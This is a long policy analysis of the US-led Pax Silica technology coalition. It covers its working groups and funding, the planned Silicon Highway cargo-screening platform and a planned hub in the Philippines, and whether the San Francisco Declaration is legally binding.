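Critics of Pax Silica object that its members are exchanging dependence on China for dependence on the United States. They gained a good example in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The shutdown was worldwide, and the company called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026).

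The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The interruption lasted less than three weeks. It was not economic coercion, because Washington had made no demand of foreign governments, but it was a supply disruption for a British or Japanese company that had built a product on one of the models. The company could not have prepared by keeping a stock, as a factory can by storing gallium for months, because a customer who reaches a model over the internet loses access as soon as the developer switches it off.

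Eleven days after Anthropic's models went offline, and before they returned, Helberg published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), an essay criticizing countries that try to avoid this kind of dependence. "Digital sovereignty" usually means that a country controls its own computing infrastructure, data and AI models, which Helberg considers a mistake. Helberg imagines a conference at which forty governments each promise a national cloud and a national AI model. They then spend billions on companies that all do the same thing in markets too small for any of them, while other firms invent something new, a result Helberg calls "synchronized mediocrity".

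Helberg proposes "innovation sovereignty" instead, the ability to create what does not yet exist. The main example is 5G, where the United States had no large domestic manufacturer of the radio equipment and did not try to build one. American companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on the cloud services, software and AI that run over the networks. Helberg describes Pax Silica as a "coalition of capabilities" on the same principle, in which one partner's computing power is combined with another's minerals, talent or capital. The countries would share the technology, but each would keep what its own firms and institutions learn from using it.

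The economic part of this argument is strong, because forty countries cannot each train a leading AI model and most would do better to use someone else's. The 5G example is less helpful, because the equipment came from Nokia in Finland and Ericsson in Sweden, and neither country was likely to cut off the United States. An American carrier also owns the radio masts it has paid for, whereas a company in Seoul or Mumbai that rents access to an American model owns nothing that would keep working after an order like the one in June.

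Helberg also predicts that American firms will be the only ones at the frontier and will keep its "fat margins" and high valuations. This is unlikely to reassure partners. If the Americans keep the most profitable work while Australia supplies minerals and Qatar supplies gas, some partners will want a different division of labour.

The American government has rejected Helberg's reasoning in a case where the United States depends on another country. China can refine rare earths more cheaply than MP Materials, so by the logic of his essay the United States should buy them from China and spend its money on something new. The government pays for a second refinery because it does not trust China. Duplication can be sensible if a supplier might use its position against its customers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far other countries can trust the United States.

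Before the signing, the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, and several EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with extra tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips, so a European official could easily worry that a broad promise to protect AI supply chains would become an argument against the EU's own digital laws.

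Israel's answer is "Collaborative Sovereignty", Erez Askal's phrase for protecting technological independence together. In Israel National News, Askal linked it to "deep alliances" and to what Israel can contribute, including its experience in defence and cybersecurity. Like Helberg, he rejects isolation, but the concept also includes relying less on external suppliers. It is unclear whether an American chip company would count as an external supplier or as part of the alliance.

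The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy, including Israel, India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom would have had almost unrestricted access. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but five of the nine governments that signed the declaration with the United States had learned that an American official could give them less access to chips than the other four.

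The critics are mostly right about chips and AI models, because the dependence on American companies is older than Pax Silica and nothing in the reported text would reduce it. They are mostly wrong about minerals, since new refineries in Australia, Malaysia and South Korea would give buyers more choice, and the United States needs their gallium as much as anyone. Mutual dependence also gives the partners some protection, as American AI companies could not build their data centres without Korean memory and Japanese wafers. Smaller signatories with less to withhold have more reason to worry.

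### Pressure between signatories

ANI's summary does not attribute economic coercion to any particular country or to "hostile actors", so its literal wording also covers pressure by one signatory on another. This could happen, since several of the ten have put this kind of pressure on each other within the past decade.

| Measure | Aim | Economic coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE and three other Arab states cut trade and transport links with Qatar, 2017–2021 | Thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera | Yes |
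| Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals for South Korea, 2019–2023 | Japan cited security. South Korea saw revenge for court rulings on wartime forced labour | Disputed |
| The United States put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods, 2025–2026 | To make India stop buying Russian oil | Yes |
| The United States threatened the United Kingdom and seven other European countries with tariffs, January 2026 | To obtain Greenland from Denmark | Yes, although it was only a threat |
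| US tariffs on steel from most countries | To protect American steelmakers | Usually not |

The last column applies the EU's definition of coercion by analogy. Whether a tariff meets that definition depends on whether the government imposing it wants a policy change in return.

Two of these disputes directly affected materials used to make chips. Qatar supplied about a quarter of the world's helium in 2017 and exported it overland through Saudi Arabia. When the border closed, Qatar had to shut down both its helium plants for several weeks. In 2019 South Korean chipmakers, which relied heavily on Japan for the three chemicals, rushed to find other sources.

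The timing of the American cases is awkward for Pax Silica. Trump threatened the United Kingdom five weeks after the two countries signed the founding declaration against "coercive dependencies", and withdrew the threat four days later. He removed the extra tariff on India in February 2026 in return for its promise to stop buying Russian oil, and India joined Pax Silica the same month.

The signatories are unlikely to use the declaration against the United States, which convened the meeting and leads the initiative. The accounts include no procedure by which Britain or India could bring a complaint against it, and the ten call themselves "aligned partners" in the closing passage, which suggests that they had outside threats in mind. A British minister could still cause Washington some embarrassment by quoting the declaration in response to the next tariff threat, but a clause ruling out such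 measures among the ten would carry more weight. Adding that clause would also be a cheaper way than building a refinery to convince the Europeans that they are not exchanging one dependence for another.

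## The five working groups and the money behind them

The San Francisco Declaration proposes five working groups to turn the ten governments' common objectives into practical cooperation, according to ANI's summary in Times of Oman. The governments will need somewhere to negotiate if they want to share gallium reserves or rule out tariff threats against each other.

Helberg had promised such groups almost ten months earlier, at the Hudson Institute in January 2026. He divided the work of Pax Silica into membership, policy and projects, and said that "functional working groups" would draw on each partner's expertise as the coalition grew. By November the State Department had invited bids for a cargo-checking project in Panama, but the working groups were still a proposal.

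### What the groups could produce

ANI gives the names of the groups but not their tasks, so the examples below are possibilities and not plans.

The group on pro-innovation policy could compare national AI laws and suggest where to align them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows fines for companies that don't tell users they are dealing with AI, while Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. A company that sells the same chatbot in both countries would benefit from a common form of notice. Pressing South Korea to weaken its law would be more contentious. According to ANI, the signatories also want to protect private investment and keep a level playing field, and American companies could cite both aims against rules they dislike.

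Another group would promote the adoption of AI in key sectors. For example, hospitals in Britain and Japan could test the same diagnostic software and share the results, so that each health service needed fewer trials of its own. Some partners may suspect a commercial motive, since the group could easily become a channel for selling American AI. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), the funding notice for the Panama project, states that the Pax Silica Fund supports an executive order on exporting American AI technology.

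The supply-chain group could list the parts that only one or two companies make and name an official in each country for the others to contact during a shortage. In a crisis such as a Chinese gallium embargo, this group would be the most useful of the five. Companies may be reluctant to tell it how much stock they hold, because their competitors' governments would also be taking part.

The group on security and resilience could agree on minimum standards for guarding unpublished model weights, or warn members when somebody steals chip designs. It would have to avoid duplicating other work, such as that of the international network of government institutes that test advanced AI. Six of the ten signatories already belong to that network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

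Press accounts of the declaration name no chair, deadline, budget or reporting duty for any of the groups. ANI refers to their "proposed establishment", and Maxwell writes that the governments "plan to establish" them. No account reports that officials assigned to any of the groups have met. But the governments signed the declaration only three weeks ago, and governments often need longer than that to agree on a meeting date.

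### What a safe harbour might be

The remaining group is to deal with "safe harbours and supply chain security hubs". A safe harbour can be a port where ships shelter or, in law, a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. Under such a rule, a government could promise not to punish a chip distributor that had made the required checks on a buyer who later turned out to be a smuggler.

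Bureaucracy Times refers to "secure industrial hubs" and Radar Digital to "secure investment and supply hubs", so both took the group's subject to be places. That reading fits a concern Helberg raised in March 2026, after the war with Iran had disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. He spoke of what happens when "corridors, cables and ports, become the battlefield", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

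A hub in this sense is a site where a government brings together several steps of the supply chain, such as mineral processing, chip packaging and data centres, and provides land, power and protection. The legal meaning may still be relevant, because governments often attract companies to these sites with privileges like tax breaks or faster customs clearance.

### The planned hub in the Philippines

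The industrial hub planned for New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, gives an idea of the scale. Maxwell compares it to 3,000 football fields. An American football field covers about 1.32 acres, so the site would measure roughly:

3,000 × 1.32 acres = 3,960 acres, or 16 square kilometres

This is about a sixth of the planned area of New Clark City, a government development on part of a former American military reservation. The Philippine government has agreed to develop the hub, which would combine manufacturing with data centres, but it is still at the planning stage.

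The Philippines has good reason to want the hub, which could keep more of the skilled work and profit at home. Electronics are the country's largest export, but its factories mostly assemble and test chips that other countries have designed and made. The country is also the world's second-largest producer of nickel, much of which it ships abroad as unprocessed ore.

Opponents are worried about the people who live nearby. Tens of thousands have joined protests, according to Maxwell, and more than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and activists say the project could strain supplies of water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Government estimates put the hub's water use at up to 90 million litres a day. If one person uses 150 litres a day at home, the same amount would supply:

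90,000,000 ÷ 150 = 600,000 people

The estimate is a maximum, and the hub could draw less from local supplies by recycling water. Disputes over land are harder to solve with engineering. In late 2019, the state corporation in charge of New Clark City told Ayta families near a new stadium there to leave and disputed their legal claim to the area, so their distrust of the next project is understandable.

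Maxwell does not report the site's legal terms or either government's reply to the protesters. The Philippines already has hundreds of economic zones, where companies get tax breaks and simpler customs procedures but remain under Philippine law. A zone that gave a foreign government special rights would be much more controversial, particularly on land that the United States controlled for most of the twentieth century.

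The Philippines has agreed to host a hub but may have no seat in the working group on hubs because it did not sign the declaration. The signatories would also face opposition if they built at home. San Francisco and Oakland approved temporary bans on new data centres in October 2026, about five weeks before the signing, and Oakland has since extended its ban to October 2027.

### The Pax Silica Fund

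Governments often announce money long before they spend it. In the United States, Congress first has to appropriate the money by passing a law that lets a department spend a set amount for a specific purpose. The department then obligates the money by signing a contract or making an award, and pays it out as the work proceeds.

On 23 March 2026 Helberg said that the United States planned to contribute $250 million to an investment consortium that would include SoftBank, Temasek and Mubadala, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). The consortium would bring together investors who manage as much as $1 trillion in assets, but they have not promised to put all of it into Pax Silica.

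Three days later the State Department announced that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million" to a new Pax Silica Fund, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. This is almost certainly the same $250 million. The money is foreign assistance for minerals, infrastructure and factories that support chip supply chains. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Helberg called the fund "a really great way to leverage public dollars", that is, to use a small public contribution to attract larger private ones. For example, a government might agree to take the first losses if a mine fails.

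Bureaucracy Times examined public records and could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated, or how much the department had obligated or paid out. But according to the funding notice, the fund includes some appropriated money from the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022. That law provided $100 million a year for five years for work with foreign partners on secure chips and telecommunications.

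The State Department could therefore reach part of its $250 million by relabeling money it already had. It may not be able to reach the full amount that way, because it had committed some of the older fund to other projects before Pax Silica existed.

| | Announced | Appropriated | Obligated or spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | Partly, through the CHIPS Act. The amount is unclear | No total confirmed |
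| Silicon Highway, which the fund would pay for | Up to about $50 million | The notice names CHIPS Act money as the source | No award confirmed |
| Five working groups | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

### How Silicon Highway would check a shipment

Silicon Highway is the cargo-verification platform that the State Department plans to launch in Panama, evidently as an alternative to China's LOGINK. Suppose a company sends a container of AI servers through Panama to a data centre in Chile. Going by the funding notice, the check would work roughly like this:

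1. The company submits the usual customs data, such as the cargo manifest, and can add documents such as invoices.
2. An AI system compares the documents, looks for anomalies and gives the shipment a risk score.
3. An inspection site adds X-ray images and detailed photographs. AI models look for goods that differ from the declaration, unusual densities and wrong quantities.
4. If the shipment passes, the company can qualify for a register of trusted shippers, whose goods get "Fast Lane" treatment from customs.
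5. The system records the container's movements in a log from the freight facility to the destination port.

Each company that handles the container would sign its log entry with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm who signed the entry and detect any later change to it. A dishonest company could still sign a false entry, for example by labeling a box of banned chips as ordinary ones. The X-rays and photographs are meant to catch this, though two chips with very different performance can look much alike on a scan.

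False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed smugglers. Imagine that 10,000 shipments pass through in a month and 10 of them contain smuggled chips. If the AI system flags 90% of the smuggled shipments and only 2% of the honest ones, it will flag:

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 smuggled shipments
- 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 honest shipments

Only about 4% of the flagged shipments would contain smuggled chips. These numbers are invented, but the share is low whenever smuggling is rare. Inspectors would still do better than by opening containers at random, which would turn up smuggled chips once in a thousand tries. But an honest company that the system keeps flagging would need a way to correct its record, and Bureaucracy Times lists error correction among the unresolved questions. The proposal doesn't let the AI approve or reject cargo by itself, so customs officers would still decide under national law.

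The operator could also have a conflict of interest. In the U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026), an applicant asked about bidders that also run shipping or customs businesses. Such a company might score its competitors' cargo or learn who their customers are. The department answered that bidders must disclose conflicts of interest and that it would put any necessary safeguards in the award, so their adequacy will depend on the award's text.

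### Has anyone won the award?

The U.S. Department of State planned up to three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, but the total, including any expansion beyond Panama, would stay at about $50 million, "pending availability of funds". The department's public listing gives the expected funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times treats this as a discrepancy that needs explaining, not as evidence that there was no money.

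The department was answering applicants' questions by 17 July but did not publicise the competition until 12 August, which was also the deadline for questions. La Prensa's *Estados Unidos abre licitaciones del programa piloto con Panamá* (2026) reported the announcement the next day. Applications closed on 20 August, and the department declined to extend the deadline to 8 September. A company that first heard of the project from the announcement had eight days to plan a customs system for Panama and several other countries.

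Work was due to start on 30 September, and the department promised to notify unsuccessful applicants by 30 November. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify a recipient, an obligation or the start of operations. Its *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026), published on 3 December, still treated the recipient as an open question. The department may have chosen a winner without announcing it, but no award has been publicly confirmed.

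A private platform with some of the same functions as Silicon Highway was already operating in Panama, so it is reasonable to ask what the new money would add. The department told applicants that Silicon Highway would connect the software that shippers, ports and customs officials already use.

If the project goes ahead, the department expects to choose the next countries about twelve months after it starts. The notice lists 21 priority countries and economies, including all nine that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. American funding would normally last 24 months, after which the money would have to come from elsewhere.

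Silicon Highway may also be the same project as Pax Pass, which Helberg announced at the June 2026 summit. The National quotes him describing Pax Pass as a platform to "transform how trusted partners move critical goods". It would use pre-approved processing, cargo verification and AI risk assessment, the same three features as Silicon Highway. The notice does not use the name Pax Pass, so the two could be separate, but there is not enough evidence to count them as two projects.

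### What Congress has asked for

The Senate Appropriations Committee, which helps decide how much each department can spend, has asked the State Department for a strategy on Pax Silica. The request is in the committee's explanatory statement for the 2027 budget year. According to Bureaucracy Times, the strategy should also cover foreign AI technologies and supply chains, cooperation with other countries on economic security, and American interests.

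The committee's statement is not a law, but departments usually comply with such requests because the same committee will consider their budget again the following year. Even so, a strategy could describe the aims of Pax Silica at length without saying who had received money. Congress would learn more from a table of the amounts appropriated, obligated and spent for each project.

The company that builds Silicon Highway would have much stricter duties than the working groups. It would have to report to the State Department every quarter on its spending and progress, including how many shipments it had screened, cleared and flagged. The department would check the results again six and twelve months after the award ended. The notice does not commit the department to publishing the reports.

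### Principles without machinery

Critics of the founding declaration complained, fairly, that it contained principles but no way to carry them out. If the signatories wanted to draw the perimeter that the Elcano Royal Institute described, somebody would have to decide what belonged inside it, and the declaration gave nobody that job.

Pax Silica has since acquired some administrative structure, but most of it is American. The State Department runs the fund and would have to approve every foreign participant in Silicon Highway. Helberg, as Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, makes the final decision on the award. Panama can refuse to connect its customs system, but it does not choose the builder.

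The working groups would be the first part of Pax Silica in which the ten governments could shape policy together. Smaller members have the most to gain, because they have little bargaining power when they deal with Washington on their own. Elcano similarly argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its position and suits American interests.

Pax Silica is not the first attempt at such a coalition, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). In 2021 the United States and the European Union started a Trade and Technology Council with ten working groups, each jointly led. By the end of 2022 they had achieved modest but useful results, agreeing to warn each other of chip shortages and to share information about their subsidies for chipmakers. The council stopped meeting after Trump returned to office, so even groups with leaders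 and regular meetings depended on political support.

The five proposed groups only partly address the critics' objections. They would give officials a place to meet, but they have no known staff, money or decision-making power. A chair from outside the United States would be a good sign, as would a published date for the first meeting. The supply-chain group would be a sensible place to start, because its contact list would need almost no budget.

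## Whether the declaration binds anyone

The ten governments almost certainly have no legal duty to set up the five working groups. The San Francisco Declaration looks like a political commitment, a promise that governments do not mean to be binding under international law. Radar Digital reads it as political cooperation without obligations equivalent to those of a treaty. The word "declaration" does not prove that it is non-binding, however, because international courts have found binding agreements in documents with less formal titles.

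### Treaties and political commitments

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states and governed by international law, whatever its title. The San Francisco Declaration is in writing and ten states signed it, so whether it is a treaty depends on whether international law governs it. Many agreements between governments fall outside international law. For example, the host country's property law usually governs an embassy's lease, and no law governs a statement of shared political aims.

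Some of the declaration's signatories are not parties to the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, and India and Singapore never joined. This makes little difference, since courts and governments treat the convention's main rules as customary law, which applies to states in general.

Suppose South Korea promised Japan five tonnes of gallium if China imposed an embargo, and then kept the metal for its own factories. If the promise was in a treaty, South Korea would have broken international law. Japan could demand compensation or go to a court whose jurisdiction both countries had accepted. It could also take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be illegal, such as suspending its own duties under another treaty with South Korea.

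If South Korea's promise was political, Japan could protest, cancel a summit or refuse the next favour, but it could not claim compensation. Breaking the promise might damage South Korea's reputation about as much as if it were legally binding, which is why governments bother to make political commitments. Such commitments are also quick to write and easy to change. Proposing five working groups hardly justifies the effort of making a treaty in the US constitutional sense, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

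### Why the title does not decide the matter

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels to discuss their rival claims to the seabed of the Aegean. They issued an unsigned joint press communiqué saying they had decided that the International Court of Justice should resolve the dispute. Greece took the case to the Court the following year, and Turkey objected that it had never agreed to let the Court decide.

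The Court ruled in 1978, in *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf*, that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement. To decide whether the Greek and Turkish prime ministers' communiqué was one, the judges looked at its terms and the circumstances in which it was drawn up. For months before and after the prime ministers met, their governments had discussed a further agreement to submit the case to the Court jointly. The judges concluded that the communiqué did not commit Turkey to accept a case that Greece brought alone.

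In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, by contrast, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed them in Doha in December 1990, after discussing islands and waters that Qatar and Bahrain both claimed. Under the minutes, the Saudi king would continue to mediate until May 1991, after which the parties could submit the dispute to the Court. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had signed only a record of a political understanding, and that he could not have meant more because Bahrain's constitution required further steps for such a treaty.

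The Court rejected this in 1994 by 15 votes to 1. It held that the minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted. The minister had signed the minutes, and his later explanation of what he had meant did not change their legal status.

Even strong wording does not always make a declaration binding. In 2002 China and the members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea in which "the Parties concerned undertake" to resolve disputes peacefully. The Philippines later brought a case against China, and in 2015 the arbitrators found that the declaration was not a binding agreement on how to settle disputes. Its signatories had repeatedly called it a political document, and they were still negotiating a binding code to follow it.

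### Reading the declaration for obligations

The best evidence of the San Francisco Declaration's wording is a sentence that ANI quotes in Times of Oman. In it, the governments "affirm" that protecting the technologies and infrastructure is "a shared endeavour", refer to "each participant" and describe themselves as "aligned partners". The opening of the US State Department's release, which Targeted News Service reproduces, also refers to "nine Pax Silica participants". State Department guidance advises officials who want a non-binding text to write "participants" instead of "parties" and to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake". British guidance similarly reserves "shall" for treaties.

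The other verbs in ANI's report are a journalist's paraphrase, so they are weaker evidence of whether the declaration is binding. ANI writes that the governments are "committing" to cooperate, but reporters often use firmer language than diplomats. For example, MLex also used "commit" for the June 2026 *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in which governments "aim", "plan", "seek", "intend" and, in the last sentence, "aspire".

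The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is a better guide to how these governments word their declarations. It contains no "shall". Its signatories mostly affirm, recognise, believe and encourage, and where they mention action, they intend to take it "as appropriate". Their firmest promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners, which a government can keep by trying, even if it fails. The sentence that ANI quotes suggests that the San Francisco signatories did not switch to treaty language eleven months later.

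A treaty usually has final clauses that explain how it works as law. No account of the San Francisco Declaration mentions any, and the founding declaration has none.

Treaties normally specify when they enter into force, such as on signature or after a certain number of ratifications. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty, partly because it was to enter into force on signature.

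A treaty may name a court or arbitrators to settle disagreements about its meaning, and often requires members to give notice before leaving. A government can abandon a political commitment immediately, though it may face diplomatic consequences.

Governments can remove doubt by stating that they do not intend to be legally bound, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in the terms of their May 2025 trade deal. No such statement appears in the accounts of the San Francisco Declaration. Its absence is weak evidence that the declaration is binding, since many purely political statements also lack one.

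Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, governments must register their treaties with the United Nations. No registration of the declaration has been reported, but this means little after three weeks because registration often takes months. Even a longer delay wouldn't prove that the declaration isn't binding. Qatar registered the Doha minutes only in June 1991, over Bahrain's protest, and the judges did not treat the delay as a sign that the minutes were not binding.

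**The rank of those who signed.** Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries without showing written authority. Other officials generally need a document called full powers. A photo caption accompanying Combs's report calls the signatories' representatives only "officials". The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026) reports that South Korea's Second Vice Foreign Minister, Kim Jina, met a senior State Department official around that time. This may indicate the level at which South Korea took part, but it doesn't show who signed.

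A signer's rank doesn't always show whether a document is binding. Somalia's memorandum with Kenya was binding, though the Somali signer was a planning minister, who had written authority to sign. President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and human rights in Europe, but it was not binding.

The declaration's main promises are also difficult to break. The wording in the table is ANI's, except for "a shared endeavour", which comes from the declaration.

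| Promise | Wording | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect technologies and infrastructure together | "a shared endeavour" | Knowingly helping a hostile actor steal a partner's chip designs. Little short of that |
| Enforce national policies more strongly | "calls for stronger enforcement" | Ignoring known smugglers or dismissing the inspectors. There is no agreed starting level |
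| Deal with coercion, disruption and non-market practices | "recognised the importance of addressing" | Almost nothing, since a government can recognise a problem and leave it alone |
| Diversify supply | "essential to strengthening collective resilience" | Almost nothing, without a target or a date |
| Share the benefits of new technology | "importance of ensuring mutually beneficial access" | Perhaps cutting a partner off from AI chips altogether |
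| Set up five working groups | "proposed establishment" | Refusing to discuss them at all |

The promise on enforcement comes closest to an obligation, because it concerns something each government can do. But Singapore could double its server inspections or add one customs officer, and either would be stronger enforcement.

### The argument against a legal duty

The argument that no signatory has acquired a legal duty can be set out in four premises:

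1. A text is a treaty only if the governments intended to bind themselves, judging by its words and the circumstances.
2. The words of the San Francisco Declaration express aims and not obligations.
3. Nothing in the circumstances of the signing suggests that the governments intended more.
4. No other rule of international law turns these aims into obligations.

The Court judges intention by the text. The best objection to making intention the test, that governments could decide afterwards what they meant, therefore applies only to private intentions. Bahrain tried this and lost. A signatory's officials could not defeat a clear obligation by saying that their government had never wanted one, or create one by describing a vague sentence as a firm promise.

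Vague wording alone does not prove that the declaration expresses only aims, because real treaties contain equally vague clauses. In the North Atlantic Treaty, for example, NATO members promise to encourage economic collaboration with each other, and this promise is law although nobody can measure it. But that treaty also contains ratification and withdrawal provisions and several definite duties, which make it plain that the whole text was meant to be law. The reported parts of the San Francisco Declaration contain no definite duty that would show its vague clauses were meant to be law.

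The circumstances of the signing leave more room for doubt. The Doha minutes had no elaborate final clauses either, and the State Department presented the San Francisco Declaration as more than a statement of principles, calling it "a common baseline and a path to act on it". But the minutes allowed Qatar to take a specific step after a specific date. The path the State Department describes leads to working groups that do not yet exist, and a proposal to negotiate later usually suggests that the governments have not bound themselves now.

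One objection to the fourth premise is that a government can bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 France announced through its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand had sued over the tests, and in the *Nuclear Tests* cases the Court ruled that the French statements were legally binding because France had made them publicly and intended to be bound. The two countries did not need to accept the statements or give anything in return.

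France's undertaking does not show that each of the ten governments made ten binding promises in San Francisco, because France promised to stop one identifiable activity and anybody could check whether it had. In 1986 the Court declined to treat a remark by Mali's president to a journalist as binding, noting that Mali and its neighbour could easily have made a normal agreement if they had wanted one. The ten governments had an even better opportunity to write an obligation, since they were in the same room with a text in front of them, and they evidently did not take it.

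A signatory could still take on a binding duty through a later statement, separate from the declaration. If South Korea's president announced that the country would send Japan five tonnes of gallium within a month of any Chinese embargo, Japan would have a serious argument that the announcement bound South Korea.

The duty of good faith doesn't make the declaration binding either. It requires states to carry out their obligations honestly, but the International Court of Justice held in 1988 that it does not create an obligation where none exists. A signatory might also argue that it lost money by relying on a partner's assurances. For example, an Australian gallium producer might expand because its government expected orders from the other nine signatories. Australia would then have to show that the others had clearly promised to buy, and nothing in the reported text mentions purchases. In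 2018 the Court rejected a similar argument from Bolivia, which cited decades of Chilean statements about negotiating Bolivia's access to the Pacific.

The conclusion is therefore very likely correct, although the second and third premises depend partly on ANI's paraphrase. A single sentence with "shall", a named action and a deadline would change the analysis for that action, but at least one of ANI, Radar Digital and the State Department's publicity would probably have mentioned it.

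The Elcano Royal Institute had already called the founding declaration a non-binding declaration of intent in January 2026, and a political signal rather than a new set of policies, according to Science and Technology Daily. The Chinese newspaper quoted this to belittle the San Francisco Declaration. The institute's description is fair, but plenty of useful diplomacy consists of political signals.

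### What the International Law Commission is doing

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of 34 legal experts, has been studying this kind of text. It added "non-legally binding international agreements" to its programme in 2023 and appointed the French lawyer Mathias Forteau to lead the work. Governments sign many such documents, and ministries often disagree about what they have signed.

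Forteau's first report, in 2024, dealt with the project's scope and name. Some members of the Commission would prefer to call a non-binding text an "instrument" or "arrangement", because "agreement" suggests a legal obligation. The second report, in 2025, examined how to distinguish such a text from a treaty and proposed draft conclusions. Forteau planned to deal later with the legal effects that a non-binding text can still have. The conclusions will not bind anyone, but judges often rely on the Commission's work.

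One such effect, already fairly well established, is that a non-binding text can influence how a treaty is interpreted. In 2018 the Commission concluded that judges interpreting a treaty may consider a later agreement among its members about its meaning, even if that agreement is not binding.

American lawyers could cite the San Francisco Declaration at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where China brought a complaint against American chip controls in December 2022. WTO rules let members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests in certain situations, and the declaration could serve as evidence that ten governments regard economic security as fundamental to national security. Its value would be modest, because China and more than 150 other members did not sign it, so the lawyers could not present it as the WTO members' common understanding.

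### What the State Department must tell Congress

The US State Department must report some non-binding international documents to Congress, as well as binding ones. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally covered binding agreements made without the Senate's approval. Congress extended it to some non-binding documents in December 2022, after years of complaints that administrations were choosing non-binding forms to avoid scrutiny, and the change took effect in September 2023.

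The US rules on non-binding instruments apply to a document made with a foreign government if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee asks for it in writing. The rules call such a document a "qualifying non-binding instrument". Documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt, but the State Department convened the San Francisco meeting.

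Each month the department must send Congress the qualifying documents from the previous month, with an explanation of the legal authority for each. It must also publish them, normally within 120 days after they take effect. For a document that took effect on 15 November 2026, the deadline would be 15 March 2027.

The San Francisco Declaration probably qualifies. Ten governments signed it, the State Department describes it as the start of a working partnership, and Pax Silica is among the administration's main projects in economic diplomacy. The department could argue that a statement of shared principles changes no policy and so has no significant impact, but that would be hard to reconcile with its press release. Even then, a letter from a senior member of either foreign affairs committee would make the declaration qualify.

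The Senate Appropriations Committee's request does not have this effect, because it comes from a different committee and is for a Pax Silica strategy rather than the declaration itself.

The department has already published the declaration, so a report to Congress would be useful mainly for explaining the legal authority. Congress could learn, for example, whether the department thinks existing law allows it to share companies' confidential export records with the other nine governments. Reporting the declaration would not make it binding, and it would not become invalid if the department failed to report it.

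### How the Wassenaar lists become law

A non-binding agreement can still lead to prison sentences when governments base national laws on it, as with the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members founded it without a treaty and agreed that each government would carry out the measures at its own discretion. A company can violate the national laws based on the arrangement, but not the arrangement itself.

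Experts from the member governments negotiate a change to the common list, and the members adopt it by consensus at a meeting usually held in December. Each government then amends its own control list. From that point, an exporter who ships a newly controlled item without a required licence commits an offence under national law. In the United States, the maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation.

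Governments can take very different amounts of time to complete the second stage. In December 2013 the members added to their list systems for delivering "intrusion software", which secretly takes data from a computer. The European Union updated its own list within about a year. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in May 2015, but security researchers objected that it would also stop them from sharing details of software flaws with colleagues abroad. The US government withdrew the proposal, got the other members to narrow the wording in 2017, and brought its own rule into effect only in March 2022.

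So for a little over seven years, an export covered by a Wassenaar entry could need a licence in Germany but not in the United States. Nobody could sue the United States for the delay. The delay did some good, though, because the final wording was better than the original.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Binding under international law | No | Almost certainly not |
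| Common list | Yes, with technical thresholds | None reported |
| Way of making decisions | Consensus of all members | None reported |
| Regular meetings | Yes, with an annual plenary | None reported |
| Exchange of information | Members report certain licences that they have refused | None reported beyond general cooperation |
| Permanent staff | A small secretariat in Vienna | None reported |
| What binds companies | National law | National law |

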